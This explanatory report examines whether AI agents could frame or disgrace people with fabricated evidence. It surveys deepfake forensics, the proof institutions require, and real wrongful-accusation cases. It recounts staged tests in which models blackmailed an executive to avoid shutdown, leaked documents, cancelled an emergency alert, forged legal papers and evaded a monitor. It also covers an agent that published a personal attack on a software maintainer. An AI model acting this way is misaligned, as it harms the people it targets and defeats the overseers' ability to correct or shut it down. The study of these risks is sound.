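# AI-fabricated evidence used to have people prosecuted or disgraced

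## What would an AI need in order to frame someone?

Framing means making an innocent person appear guilty with false evidence. The practice is much older than computers. People have planted drugs in cars and forged letters to send rivals to prison. Generative AI has added deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video, made or altered by AI, that show something that did not happen. A newer concern is that an AI system might frame someone itself. Companies now deploy AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. Some researchers fear that such an agent could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If a person stood in the way of those aims, the agent might try to get the police, a court, an employer or the public to punish that person. No confirmed case of this is known, so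 most of the evidence comes from people who framed other people and from experiments on AI models.

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent handles correspondence at a company that develops AI, and a safety official there plans to shut the agent down. One Monday the legal department receives a recording of what sounds like the official offering confidential files to a competitor. An investigator finds the files on the official's laptop. The official says she has never seen them. The company suspends her the same afternoon, and her deputy, who is new to the matter, postpones the shutdown.

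### The five steps

To frame an official, an AI agent needs a motive to remove them, a fabricated item, a channel to deliver it, an institution that acts on it, and a delay before anyone refutes it. The plan fails if any one of these is missing.

An agent has a "motive" if removing the official would help it achieve its objective and it acts on this. The term doesn't imply hatred or any other feeling. Researchers have begun to run experiments to test whether current models behave this way.

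To do harm, fabricated evidence has to reach someone with influence, from a source that person does not dismiss out of hand. Social media offer a channel with very little gatekeeping. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), an early legal survey of the technology's harms, cited research on 126,000 news stories in which Twitter users were 70 percent more likely to pass on false stories than accurate ones. Agents may also be able to approach people directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a cyber test, with some safeguards switched off, in which an agent invented identities to put pressure on a real software maintainer without any instruction to deceive. The attempt failed, and its purpose was to get code approved, not to frame anyone.

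An AI agent cannot arrest or dismiss anybody, so it depends on people in institutions who have that power and will act on the evidence they are given.

The AI would also need the fake to go unexposed until people had acted on it. Chesney and Citron describe "decisional chokepoints", short periods in which people make decisions they cannot reverse. In their example, a rival releases a compromising fake of a promising athlete just as a professional draft begins. Cautious teams choose other players, and proof of the forgery a week later does not undo their choices. A forger can also release material too early. On their account, Russian operatives stole documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign during the 2017 French presidential election, altered some and released them all, but early enough for the campaign and the press to point out the flaws.

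How long the delay lasts depends a good deal on the victim. In 2018 a doctored picture showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. In the original, she was tearing up a shooting target. Chesney and Citron say the damage was limited because the genuine picture was already in wide circulation, journalists were following the gun debate closely, and the fakery was crude. Even so, many people believed it. The official in the hypothetical case would be in a worse position. If the recording shows a private conversation that never took place, there is no original to compare it with, and no national press corps is ready to check it.

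The delay also means that a framing may succeed without a conviction. If the aim is to keep the official away from one decision, a two-week suspension that covers the decision is enough, even if she receives a full apology in the third week. An arrest might also be enough, as might suspicion strong enough that colleagues stop listening to her.

### What an agent could fabricate, and what the fabrication must survive

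Fabrications of this sort come in three kinds: deepfakes, forged documents and planted digital traces.

A deepfake has to get past people who know the victim's face, voice and habits and, if the matter becomes serious, an examiner who asks for the source device (the phone, camera or computer on which the item was first made or received). Lars Daniel, a digital forensic examiner, explains why getting past an examiner is hard in an article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the evidence rules of the US federal courts. A genuine photograph sits in a camera roll among thousands of others, with consistent metadata (the descriptive data attached to a file), and the operating system records which application created it. A file that arrives by email lacks this context. Daniel thinks such a file is very difficult to authenticate rigorously, so it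 is hard for anyone to show that it is genuine or for the victim to show that it is false.

Forged documents include deeds, invoices, letters and invented phone messages. Judge Erica Yew of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California has named doctored deeds and fabricated messages among her worries about AI in the courtroom. Forgers risk being caught because banks, registries and telephone companies keep their own records, which a forgery has to match. Daniel considers it a strong sign of fabrication when a screenshot of a threatening message has no matching entry in the phone's message database, notifications or backups.

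A planted digital trace is a file, message or log entry that someone else puts on a person's device or account so that it will pass for that person's own. The folder on the official's laptop is one example. Examining the source device is good protection against a faked stand-alone video or screenshot, but an examiner looking for a planted file will find it where a guilty person would have kept it. The dispute is then about who put the file there. Incriminating traces can also appear when nobody is framing the owner. According to an article from The Legal Intelligencer in the same Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules papers, a visit to an illicit website in a browsing history may come from a malicious pop-up or a background process.

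The fabrications can also support each other. Chesney and Citron cite a report by Harvard's Belfer Center that describes a hypothetical adversary who releases stolen genuine documents mixed with forged ones, then "leaks" a deepfake that seems to confirm the forgeries. Investigators normally treat agreement between separate items as a reason to believe them. This is sound when the items come from separate sources, but an AI agent with access to several systems could make items it fabricated itself appear to come from several sources.

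### How much proof each institution needs

Someone has to be persuaded before anyone acts against the official. How much persuasion this takes varies enormously, and the standards can be ranked from lowest to highest.

| Rung | What it takes | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Enough people find the accusation plausible | Lost reputation, harassment, pressure on an employer |
| An employer's belief | Managers think the accusation is likely true, or too risky to ignore | Suspension, loss of access, dismissal |
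| Probable cause | Police or a judge have a reasonable ground for suspicion, as US law requires for an arrest or a warrant | Arrest, search, seizure of devices |
| Preponderance of the evidence | A claim is more likely true than not | Defeat in a civil suit |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The judge or jury has no reasonable doubt left about guilt | Criminal conviction |

Less formal decision-makers, such as employers, generally act sooner and check less than courts do. A manager may decide within hours and hear only one side. A trial comes months or years after the event, with a defence lawyer present, and the court applies a separate authentication test before the jury sees an item of evidence. There are exceptions, since some employers investigate for months and a judge can sign a warrant in an afternoon, but an AI that needs speed would have good reason to target less formal decision-makers.

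Some court orders come almost as quickly as a suspension. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice with free or inexpensive software, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse in the country. He said the judge there would sign a restraining order "every single time", and Schlegel would lose his house and his guns. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reprinted his remarks. His example is hypothetical and nobody has measured how often it would work, but it is a judge's opinion of how other judges respond to an urgent request supported by a recording when the accused person is not yet present.

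Growing public awareness of deepfakes must help the victim to some extent, but it also creates what Chesney and Citron named the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake once people know that fakes are common. They observe that this dividend grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. It can hurt the innocent official, because a guilty one would deny the recording in the same words, and an institution that has heard that denial many times may stop taking it seriously.

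There are signs that courts already hear claims of deepfaked evidence fairly often. In April 2026 Daniel Capra, the reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, listed seven new cases that involved deepfakes or claims about them. In one, a Californian housing dispute, the judge found that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfakes. In the other six, somebody raised the possibility but no court confirmed it. In one of these, an Iowa defendant maintained throughout his trial for sexual abuse that the video of the act might be a deepfake, but the appeal court found no evidence for this in the record. In another, a man in Philadelphia claimed that the state had framed him, securing his conviction with body-camera footage altered by generative AI. The federal court held that some of his claims came too late and that others belonged in a different kind of proceeding, so the allegation remains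 unproven. Seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the list would not include any fake that went undetected.

### False accusations that nobody intended

Chatbots also accuse innocent people by mistake, which is a different problem. The best-documented example concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority, the chatbot answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, and Fortune (2025) reported that none of it had happened. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) notes that the story was correct about his home town and the number and sex of his children.

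The text of ChatGPT's answer is on record, but noyb's claim that OpenAI broke European data protection law is still unproven. About ten months after the filing, noyb listed the case as pending, with the Irish regulator now leading it.

The Holmen case lacks almost all of the five steps. There is no sign that ChatGPT had any aim that Holmen obstructed. It made no recording or document for others to find, the answer went to Holmen himself, and no institution acted on it. According to noyb, the model predicts likely next words, and in this case those words were false. Such an error is also easier to expose than a deliberate fabrication, because a framer would choose details with the expected checks in mind. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story once OpenAI had connected it to web search, according to noyb, which suspects that the false data may persist inside the model.

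The damage to the person can still be similar. Holmen said he was most scared that someone might read the output and believe it. An agent that reported an innocent employee to the police because of a mistaken inference would also be making an error, and the officers might be unable to tell the difference.

### What AI adds to an old crime

The most obvious change is that forgery takes less money and skill. In an essay that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted, the law professor Ed Cheng explains that courts came to trust recordings because good forgeries took special software, expertise and considerable time, and so were rare. Deepfakes may let anyone make a passable forgery with little effort. The change has been quick. Chesney and Citron recount that in 2018 a New York Times reporter who wanted to put his own face on an actor's body needed 1,861 pictures of himself, 1,023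 of the actor and, for a convincing result, an experienced helper. In Schlegel's hypothetical, a wife needs some recordings of her husband and a cheap program.

Cheng expects people to eventually trust a video no more than the witness who presents it. If he is right, the ease of forging videos will in time make forgeries less persuasive. Capra replied that fakes would still deceive jurors for a long period before then. An AI trying to frame someone soon would be acting during that period.

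Because each fabrication takes few resources, an AI can also make many attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that a single fabrication has a 2 percent chance of getting past everyone who examines it. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, particularly against one target, because the first exposed fake would alert investigators and give the victim her best argument against the second. The calculation fits better where an AI can choose among many targets or approach many institutions that do not share information.

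Finally, there may be no human author to trace. Early in 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him, as he recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The post attacked his reputation but involved no fabricated evidence of a crime. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and claimed that he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, The Decoder reported. No one has verified this. In a passage quoted on Slashdot, Shambaugh put the chance that a human had been posing as the AI at 5 percent.

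An investigator who suspects a frame-up usually asks who hated the victim and who had the opportunity. If an AI agent of unknown ownership fabricated the evidence, those questions may lead to an operator who knows nothing about it, or to nobody. A commercial provider may keep logs of what its model wrote and which tools it used, but to use them the investigator has to suspect an AI and find out whose it was before the logs expire.

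## Would an AI system try to have a person punished?

The most direct evidence about motive comes from staged tests, in which researchers place a model in a fictional workplace and record what it does when a person obstructs it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the best-known of these tests, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025.

### The blackmail experiment

VentureBeat reported that the researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into simulated companies, where each model could read the company's email and act without asking anyone. In the central scenario, the emails showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson was having an affair, and the model learned that the company would shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. Claude wrote to Johnson that if he went ahead with the shutdown, Rachel Johnson, the board and others would receive documentation of the affair.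 It added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Models from other developers did much the same. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. The models' written reasoning suggests that they understood the situation, though such reasoning can leave out things that influenced the model. In its reasoning, Grok 3 Beta called the plan "risky and unethical" and then recommended it as the best way to force a delay.

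The researchers then varied the scenario and found that either a threat to the model or a conflict between its goal and the company's plans was enough to trigger the behaviour. Some models resorted to blackmail even when the only threat was replacement by a better model with the same objectives. In a separate scenario at a military contractor, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time when the company's direction conflicted with their goals, including when nobody threatened to replace them. In the most extreme version, an executive was trapped in a server room in a life-threatening emergency, and a majority of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

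Telling the models not to jeopardise human safety or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent but did not eliminate it, according to VentureBeat. Benjamin Wright, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that the team had left out other safeguards, such as having a person or a second model check what the agent sends.

Anthropic had tried a similar scenario shortly before. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), the document a developer publishes about a model's testing, describes a test in which the model was given emails about an engineer who was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude Opus 4's values.

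### A true secret is not a forged one

In the story, Johnson really was having an affair, so the models found compromising material in the inbox and didn't need to fabricate any. The experiment shows that models will use disgrace against a person who obstructs them, but it doesn't show what a model would do if the executive had nothing to hide. A companion test could remove the affair from the emails and give the model a tool for producing documents.

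Blackmail also works differently from framing. A blackmailer needs the victim to stay in his job and use his authority as the blackmailer wishes, and has the most leverage while the secret is kept. Someone who frames a victim wants him removed and gains nothing by warning him. High rates of blackmail therefore don't directly show how often models would try to frame someone, though both acts require being willing to harm a particular person for the sake of a goal.

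One response in the experiment came closer to framing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6, instead of threatening Johnson, emailed his wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system and falsely claiming that company policy required the notice. The accusation was true, but disguising its origin is also part of what an agent would need to do to deliver a false one.

Some evidence suggests that models will forge documents too. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic. It found that the model sometimes fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, in an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. The model sometimes kept up a deception when testers questioned it. Apollo judged that these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it advised against releasing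 that version because the overall rate of deception was so high.

This result is weak evidence because Apollo told the model in most of its tests to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the early version had a serious fault that made it obey harmful instructions. Anthropic says it later fixed the fault and believes the released model behaves about as well as others, although it had no results from the same tests on the final version. Apollo's summary does not mention anyone accused in the forged papers, so these results do not show a model forging evidence to have a named person punished.

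An AI system willing to frame someone would also need the skill to hide what it was doing. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without alerting a second model that was monitoring it. It never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning, and succeeded in 19 percent of attempts when the reasoning was hidden. In one run, its side task was to leak a single access key while arranging meetings, and it openly emailed the key along with four others that nobody had asked for. A system that clumsy would soon expose itself if it tried to frame someone. But Claude Opus 4 dates from the spring of 2025, so its performance is a poor guide to what a current model could conceal.

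### When a model reports people to the authorities

An agent could also get someone punished by reporting them, even if it had nothing to gain. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, it had access to a command line, and its instructions included phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The company writes that the model would frequently take drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

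In one run, the model managed information for a simulated pharmaceutical company, with instructions to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with routine procedure. A simulated user asked it a simple question only loosely related to what followed. The model came across papers indicating that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the US Food and Drug Administration. It emailed the agency and the health department's inspector general, and copied in the news organisation ProPublica and the securities regulator's whistleblower address. The email listed the alleged violations, gave the date on which the company would destroy the data and asked for immediate intervention. The model did all this in a single turn, before the user could step in.

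Anthropic's figures do not isolate how often this happens, because they count every kind of drastic action taken on a model's own initiative, and only some of those were reports to outsiders. An automated check of 414 test transcripts found 58 cases (about 14 percent) in which Claude Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action that nobody had directly asked for. The corresponding counts for three other Claude models ranged from 36 to 45.

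Other researchers have since studied the behaviour on its own. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a dataset that Agrawal and colleagues built to evaluate how likely a model is to pass information to outsiders or to an internal authority without the user's approval. The definition covers emails to officials and the press, as well as an agent saving incriminating correspondence somewhere it had no permission to put it.

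Anthropic warns that such reporting could misfire if users give an agent incomplete or misleading information and encourage it to act. In Anthropic's own test, the researchers invented the company, the drug trial and the evidence of fraud, and the model accused the executives based on that evidence. The test is a limited example of this danger because the researchers wanted to see how the model would respond to fraud and had little reason to leave clues that the documents were false. Still, every staged test of whistleblowing also tests whether a model will accuse people on the basis of fabricated documents.

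A person or another AI agent could try to frame someone simply by placing forged documents where a reporting agent was likely to read them, much as forensic analysts say human hackers have planted files on other people's computers. The agent's report would come from inside the company, and from software rather than from someone with a grudge. It might include a fluent summary and a request for urgent action. Police tracing the accusation would first find the company's own assistant. Nobody is known to have done this, but it would not require the reporting agent to be misaligned.

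Slavkovik and colleagues think machines should be able to blow the whistle, subject to rules. Their proposed system has four parts: monitoring for breaches, reporting through authorised channels, screening and verification, and protection against retaliation and abuse, including false reports. Reports normally go first to an internal compliance office, but they can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the internal route fails. The proposal applies to reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the machine. Reports about a user fall under separate confidentiality rules, partly to avoid what they call "random snitching".

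This would help against an agent that writes to the police on a hunch, but less against a careful forger. In the formal version of the proposal, a claim passes the consistency check if it is internally coherent and no highly reliable item of evidence contradicts it. A good forgery would meet both conditions, especially if the system treated the forged item as reliable. The later investigation would then have to uncover it. Sending the report to the compliance office first keeps it from the police for a while, but that office belongs to the employer, who can suspend someone on fairly weak evidence.

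### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The agent that attacked Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, in February 2026 was operating on the open internet, not in a test. It called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it running on their own computers. It submitted a change to Matplotlib in response to a request labelled as suitable for first-time contributors, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) described as a minor potential performance improvement. Matplotlib requires every new contribution to involve a human who understands the code. Shambaugh, a volunteer, closed the request as routine.

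The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words entitled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It alleged that Shambaugh had rejected the code out of prejudice and insecurity, to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh writes that the agent went through his past contributions and searched the internet for his personal information to support a charge of hypocrisy, and that it presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later published an apology and kept submitting code to other projects.

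The invented details are the closest thing in the case to fabricated evidence, though none of them was an accusation of a crime. A person with a grievance went much further by faking a recording of a school principal in Pikesville, Maryland.

How far the agent acted alone is still disputed. Its anonymous operator said he had set it up as a social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. He claimed that his messages were mostly five to ten words long. When the agent told him about other people's comments, he usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the post drew criticism, he told it to act more professionally and left it running for six more days.

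The operator published what he said was the file that defined the agent's personality. It told the agent that it was a "scientific programming God", that it should have strong opinions, and that it should not back down if it was right. It also told the agent not to be an "asshole" or leak private information. The agent could edit this file, and the operator said he did not know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the document was. Nothing in it told the agent to attack people, and it used none of the elaborate tricks normally needed to get a model past its safety training.

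Activity records give some support to the operator's story. Shambaugh reconstructed from public data that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and that the attack appeared about eight hours in. He also thinks the research and the long posts came too quickly one after the other for a person to have produced them by hand. But these facts mainly show that an automated system wrote the text. The operator could still have sent it a short private message telling it to retaliate, and the logs that would settle the point are not public. Shambaugh's well-informed guess is that there is a 75 percent chance the agent acted without instruction or approval, and a 20 percent chance the operator directed or approved the attack.

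The harm was modest. Shambaugh called the attack on him ineffectual, though he reported in a follow-up that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. Within days, the technology site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up by accident and the site's reporter had attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised.

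Somebody without Shambaugh's unusual advantages might have fared worse. He already knew that his accuser was an AI agent, he had removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to write a detailed reply the same day. He also speculates that a future employer might ask a chatbot to review his application, and that the chatbot might find the post and describe him as prejudiced. An accusation could do harm in this way long after the people who followed the story had dismissed it.

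### Are the tests too contrived to count?

One reader of Shambaugh's blog dismissed Anthropic's experiments as advertising because the company had prompted its models to go rogue and removed the guard rails. The complaint about prompting is partly right. In the system card's version of the blackmail test, Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals and deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or replacement. Anthropic adds that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available. An agent in a real office would nearly always have such alternatives, so the 84 and 96 percent figures don't show how often an agent would blackmail a colleague in practice.

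But the prompting does not fully explain the behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, models still blackmailed people after the researchers had explicitly forbidden it, and they leaked documents even when nothing threatened them. The tests show that models can behave this way and that a plain instruction does not reliably prevent it, but they provide very little evidence of how common the behaviour would be.

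The available numbers count against a second objection, that models can tell when they are being tested and might play the villain because the plot seems to call for one. Claude Opus 4 did break off during one of Anthropic's automated audits to remark that the whole conversation rested on a fictional premise. But according to VentureBeat, Claude used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs when it concluded that the blackmail scenario was real, and in only 6.5 percent when it concluded that it was being evaluated. If it had been playing a part, it should have used blackmail more often when it concluded that it was being evaluated.

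Belief in the test may not have lowered the rate by itself, because the researchers did not assign the two beliefs at random. Claude reached them through its own reasoning, and when it reasoned carefully enough to spot the staging, it might have rejected blackmail anyway. The gap still makes good results harder to interpret. If a newer model scores close to zero on a blackmail test, it may have become safer or better at recognising tests, and we cannot tell which from the score alone.

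A related worry is that the models are repeating stories. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company as though it had been involved in the model's training. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its earlier experiments on misbehaving AI, which had ended up in the training data. Stories about a machine that turns on the person about to switch it off are very old, and a model might continue one as it would any familiar text. Shambaugh's answer is that a break-in is a break-in, whether the burglar is a career criminal or only trying it out. That is true for the victim, but the difference matters for predicting the behaviour, because a model that imitates stories should behave worst in situations that resemble them, such as when a safety official is preparing to shut it down.

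Sceptics also suspect that people are behind supposedly autonomous agents. 404 Media argued that such agents are overhyped, citing Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents where much of the activity clearly came from humans pretending to be AI. Shambaugh cites an early study from Tsinghua University that put the share at 54 percent. He thinks it makes little practical difference exactly how autonomous the agent in his own case was, since an agent that attacks on command is dangerous too. The distinction still matters here because, if the operator ordered the attack, the case shows how easily a person can use AI to harass someone but isn't evidence that an AI system would do so unprompted.

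More recent evidence comes from AISI, which reported in August 2026 that the agent with the invented identities was not the only case. It found that agents, mostly running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the cyber test's 122 runs. AISI could not establish to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional.

The strongest reason to doubt that an ordinary company faces this danger is that permission barriers keep most current systems from taking the harmful actions the researchers had elicited, according to Aengus Lynch, who worked on the blackmail study. He told VentureBeat this in June 2025, when the team knew of no such case in real use. Wright advised companies to limit what their agents may do and to keep people overseeing them. Those barriers work only where operators keep them in place, and Rathbun's operator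 said he had told his agent to answer people without asking him.

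## Would police arrest someone on fabricated evidence?

Police and prosecutors in the United States have already acted on digital evidence that was later discredited. Deputies in Florida jailed a woman over a text message she says she never sent, and federal prosecutors in Texas indicted an innocent person based on an informant's false recordings. In both cases a person handed over the evidence, which matters a good deal for what an AI agent could achieve alone.

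### The two arrests of Melissa Sims

Melissa Sims, a nurse, had recently moved from Pennsylvania to Florida with her boyfriend. In November 2024 she called the police during an argument in which, she said, he had ransacked her home. *No one verified the evidence* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2026) gives her account that he then slapped and scratched himself, and that the officers who arrived arrested her for battery. WFTV reported that he told the deputies she had punched, scratched and kicked him. A judge released her on bond and ordered her to have no contact with him.

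After that order, a forgery would have to show much less to get Sims arrested. Sending an ex-partner a rude text isn't normally a police matter. But Florida law makes it a crime to break a no-contact condition while on release for domestic violence, so one text could now put Sims back in jail.

Sims's former boyfriend then reported that she had texted him, calling him names. When she came to court for a hearing in the battery case, officers arrested her again. She later complained to LaGrone, in *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, that nobody could produce the metadata or the original message, only screenshots. LaGrone does not name the woman she interviewed, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1379* lists the interview under Sims's case.

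LaGrone reports that the former boyfriend denies creating the text. The use of AI is also only alleged. Nobody has publicly identified a program that made the message, and a person can fake a screenshot of a text with an ordinary image editor. The case is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it shows that the authorities may ask for little proof before they make an arrest.

Prosecutors took eight months to drop the bond charge. Sims told WFTV that the phone company's records proved the messages were not hers, and that a judge had doubted anyone would knowingly send a text that could get them arrested. The records are the better argument, since people do break no-contact orders. In December 2025, after she had refused a plea offer, a jury acquitted her of the original battery charge, which concerned the fight and not the text. No jury decided whether the text was forged, because prosecutors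 dropped the charge over it.

Accounts differ on some details. Pradelli and Mettendorf write that she spent two days in jail and that the second arrest came several months after the first, while WFTV reports 24 hours in jail and a gap of weeks. The Naples Press, in an extract on the AI Incident Database, reports two nights in jail over the two arrests, which may explain the different jail times.

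Sims now campaigns for a law that would set standards for AI evidence and penalties for abusing it. In July 2025, Pennsylvania's governor signed a law that makes it a felony to create deepfakes that injure, exploit or scam people. Such penalties may deter a vengeful ex-partner, but they would not deter an AI agent. Standards for evidence could help against both, but to keep someone in Sims's position out of jail, they would have to bind the police before an arrest, not only apply at trial. Herbert Dixon, a senior judge in Washington, D.C., told Pradelli and Mettendorf that police and prosecutors need to do more checking before they bring charges. In Sims's case, the officers could have started by asking to see the message on the phone that received it.

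### The informant in Texas

The Texas case, *United States v. Hernandez*, became more widely known through a January 2026 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The center asked federal judges whether any litigant before them had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the results. One judge pointed to *Hernandez*, in which an informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after giving the government false audiovisual evidence.

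That evidence had led to the indictment of an innocent person in an earlier case, which prosecutors eventually asked the court to dismiss without explanation. The details emerged only on 21 January 2026, when the informant appeared for sentencing in the Western District of Texas. By then nobody disputed that the evidence was false. The Center's summary does not explain who discovered this or how.

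It is also unclear whether the informant used AI. The survey defined a deepfake as something made with AI, so the judge may well have believed that AI was used here. But another judge answered the same question with a dispute over a zoomed-in clip from a genuine video, so evidently not all the judges kept to the definition. It is safest to describe the informant's material as false audiovisual evidence made by unknown means.

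Even so, *Hernandez* is stronger evidence than the Sims case that fabrication can work, because the person who supplied the material has admitted the crime. *Hernandez* also got further, reaching an indictment, which is a formal charge that usually follows some review by prosecutors.

Such cases may be rare. Only 15 of the 929 judges who answered the question had encountered a deepfake challenge. But the survey could easily miss such cases, because it covered challenges, and a victim whose charges are dropped early may never need to make one. Anyone who looked up the innocent person's case in the court records would have found a dismissal with no reasons given.

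### A fake that police caught

In October 2025 a woman in St. Petersburg, Florida, told police that a stranger had forced his way into her flat and sexually assaulted her. She gave them a photograph of a man sitting on her sofa. Several officers responded, according to FOX 13's *St. Pete police say woman faked crime using AI-generated image*.

A detective recognised the picture as one from an online craze for sharing AI images of a homeless man inside a home. Police wrote in charging documents, quoted by The Independent, that the woman had made the image with ChatGPT, apparently days before the alleged attack, and that they found it in a deleted folder. She admitted to police that she had lied, and said she was depressed and wanted attention, LaGrone reports. In December she pleaded no contest to making a false report, a misdemeanour, and received a fine and probation, according to The Smoking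 Gun's *Woman Guilty Of ChatGPT Rape Hoax*.

The St. Petersburg police had the original file, whose date contradicted the story, whereas the case against Sims rested on a screenshot. They were also lucky that the detective knew the craze, because she would not have recognized a picture made from scratch for one accusation.

The man in the St. Petersburg picture didn't exist, so police had nobody to arrest while they checked it. The same seems to be true of a case summarised in the OECD's *Florida Man Arrested for Using AI Deepfake Video in False Crime Report* (2026), in which a man allegedly showed officers an AI video of two men breaking into a police car. If either fake had shown an identifiable person, officers might have gone to that person's home before anyone examined the file. The St. Petersburg case shows that police can expose a crude fake when they have the original and some time,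 but not that they would do so before arresting a real suspect.

### What probable cause requires

American law requires relatively little evidence for an arrest because police often have to act before they know all the facts. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court explained that probable cause for a search means a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime, judged on all the circumstances. The standard for arrest is similar, and the Court has declined to define either as a percentage. In *District of Columbia v. Wesby* (2018), the Court said that officers do not have to rule out a suspect's innocent explanation before making an arrest.

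When police ask for a warrant, the judge normally hears only their side. An officer swears to a written statement, and the suspect doesn't know about the application. The Federal Rules of Evidence require authentication at trial, but apart from the rules on privilege they don't apply to warrant applications or grand juries. So the officer can describe a recording to the judge without first showing that it is what it appears to be.

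The suspect can challenge the warrant later, mainly under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). The suspect must show that the officer who swore the statement lied or recklessly disregarded the truth, and that the judge could not have found probable cause without the false part. If an informant or a forged file fooled an honest officer, the warrant generally stands.

Serious federal charges usually go through a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private, with no judge or defence lawyer in the room. At least twelve must agree to indict. They may indict on hearsay alone (*Costello v. United States*, 1956), and a federal prosecutor has no legal duty to show them evidence that points to innocence (*United States v. Williams*, 1992). Justice Department policy does tell prosecutors to present substantial evidence that directly negates guilt, if they know of it. This policy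 protects suspects when a prosecutor has doubts, but not when the prosecutor has been fooled and so has nothing to disclose.

A recent Nebraska case shows how much can depend on one person's account. *A Venezuelan man was accused of trying to murder an ICE officer* (Sanchez, 2026) describes the arrest of Gabriel Hurtado-Cariaco, a delivery driver, in the summer of 2025. A federal agent wrote in a complaint that Hurtado-Cariaco had thrown himself at an officer, knocked her head against the ground and choked her. Prosecutors obtained an indictment for attempted murder. Weeks after the arrest, agents found bystanders' videos on social media. A spokeswoman for the prosecutors said they downgraded the charges after reviewing the videos. Hurtado-Cariaco's public defender told Sanchez that the case would have been heading for trial without the recordings.

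Nobody has shown that the agent invented the account, and the videos did not clear Hurtado-Cariaco completely. He pleaded guilty to forcibly resisting arrest and injuring an officer, and the judge sentenced him to 14 months. But the most serious charge went forward before prosecutors had seen the best evidence, which existed only because strangers had been filming. The safety official in the hypothetical case is accused over a private conversation that never happened, so there would be no bystander video to contradict the accusation.

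### When the lead comes from a machine

Police can also arrest the wrong person when no one has accused them. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition software had linked her to surveillance images of the woman who committed it. Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. After her lawyer showed them to the police, the case collapsed, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

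Lipps was arrested because people acted on a software error, not because anyone framed her, so her case can't show that police would fall for a deliberate forgery. It does show that investigators can pursue a suspect without first seeking the records that would clear her. In her case, those records existed before the arrest and were held by a bank with no reason to lie.

A detective is supposed to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and test it. In practice, the detective may only compare the photographs and agree that the two people look alike. This adds very little, because the software selected the face for its likeness. An independent check would use a different kind of information, such as where the suspect's phone or bank card was on the day of the crime. The judge who reviews the warrant application then sees a police officer's identification of the suspect, which carries more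 weight than a software match.

A deliberate forger could benefit from the same habit. If a recording imitates the official's voice, a colleague who says it sounds like her confirms only that the imitation is good. Checking her travel records or asking the other party to the supposed conversation would be a better test. The law does not require officers who have probable cause to do either before an arrest.

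### Anonymous tips

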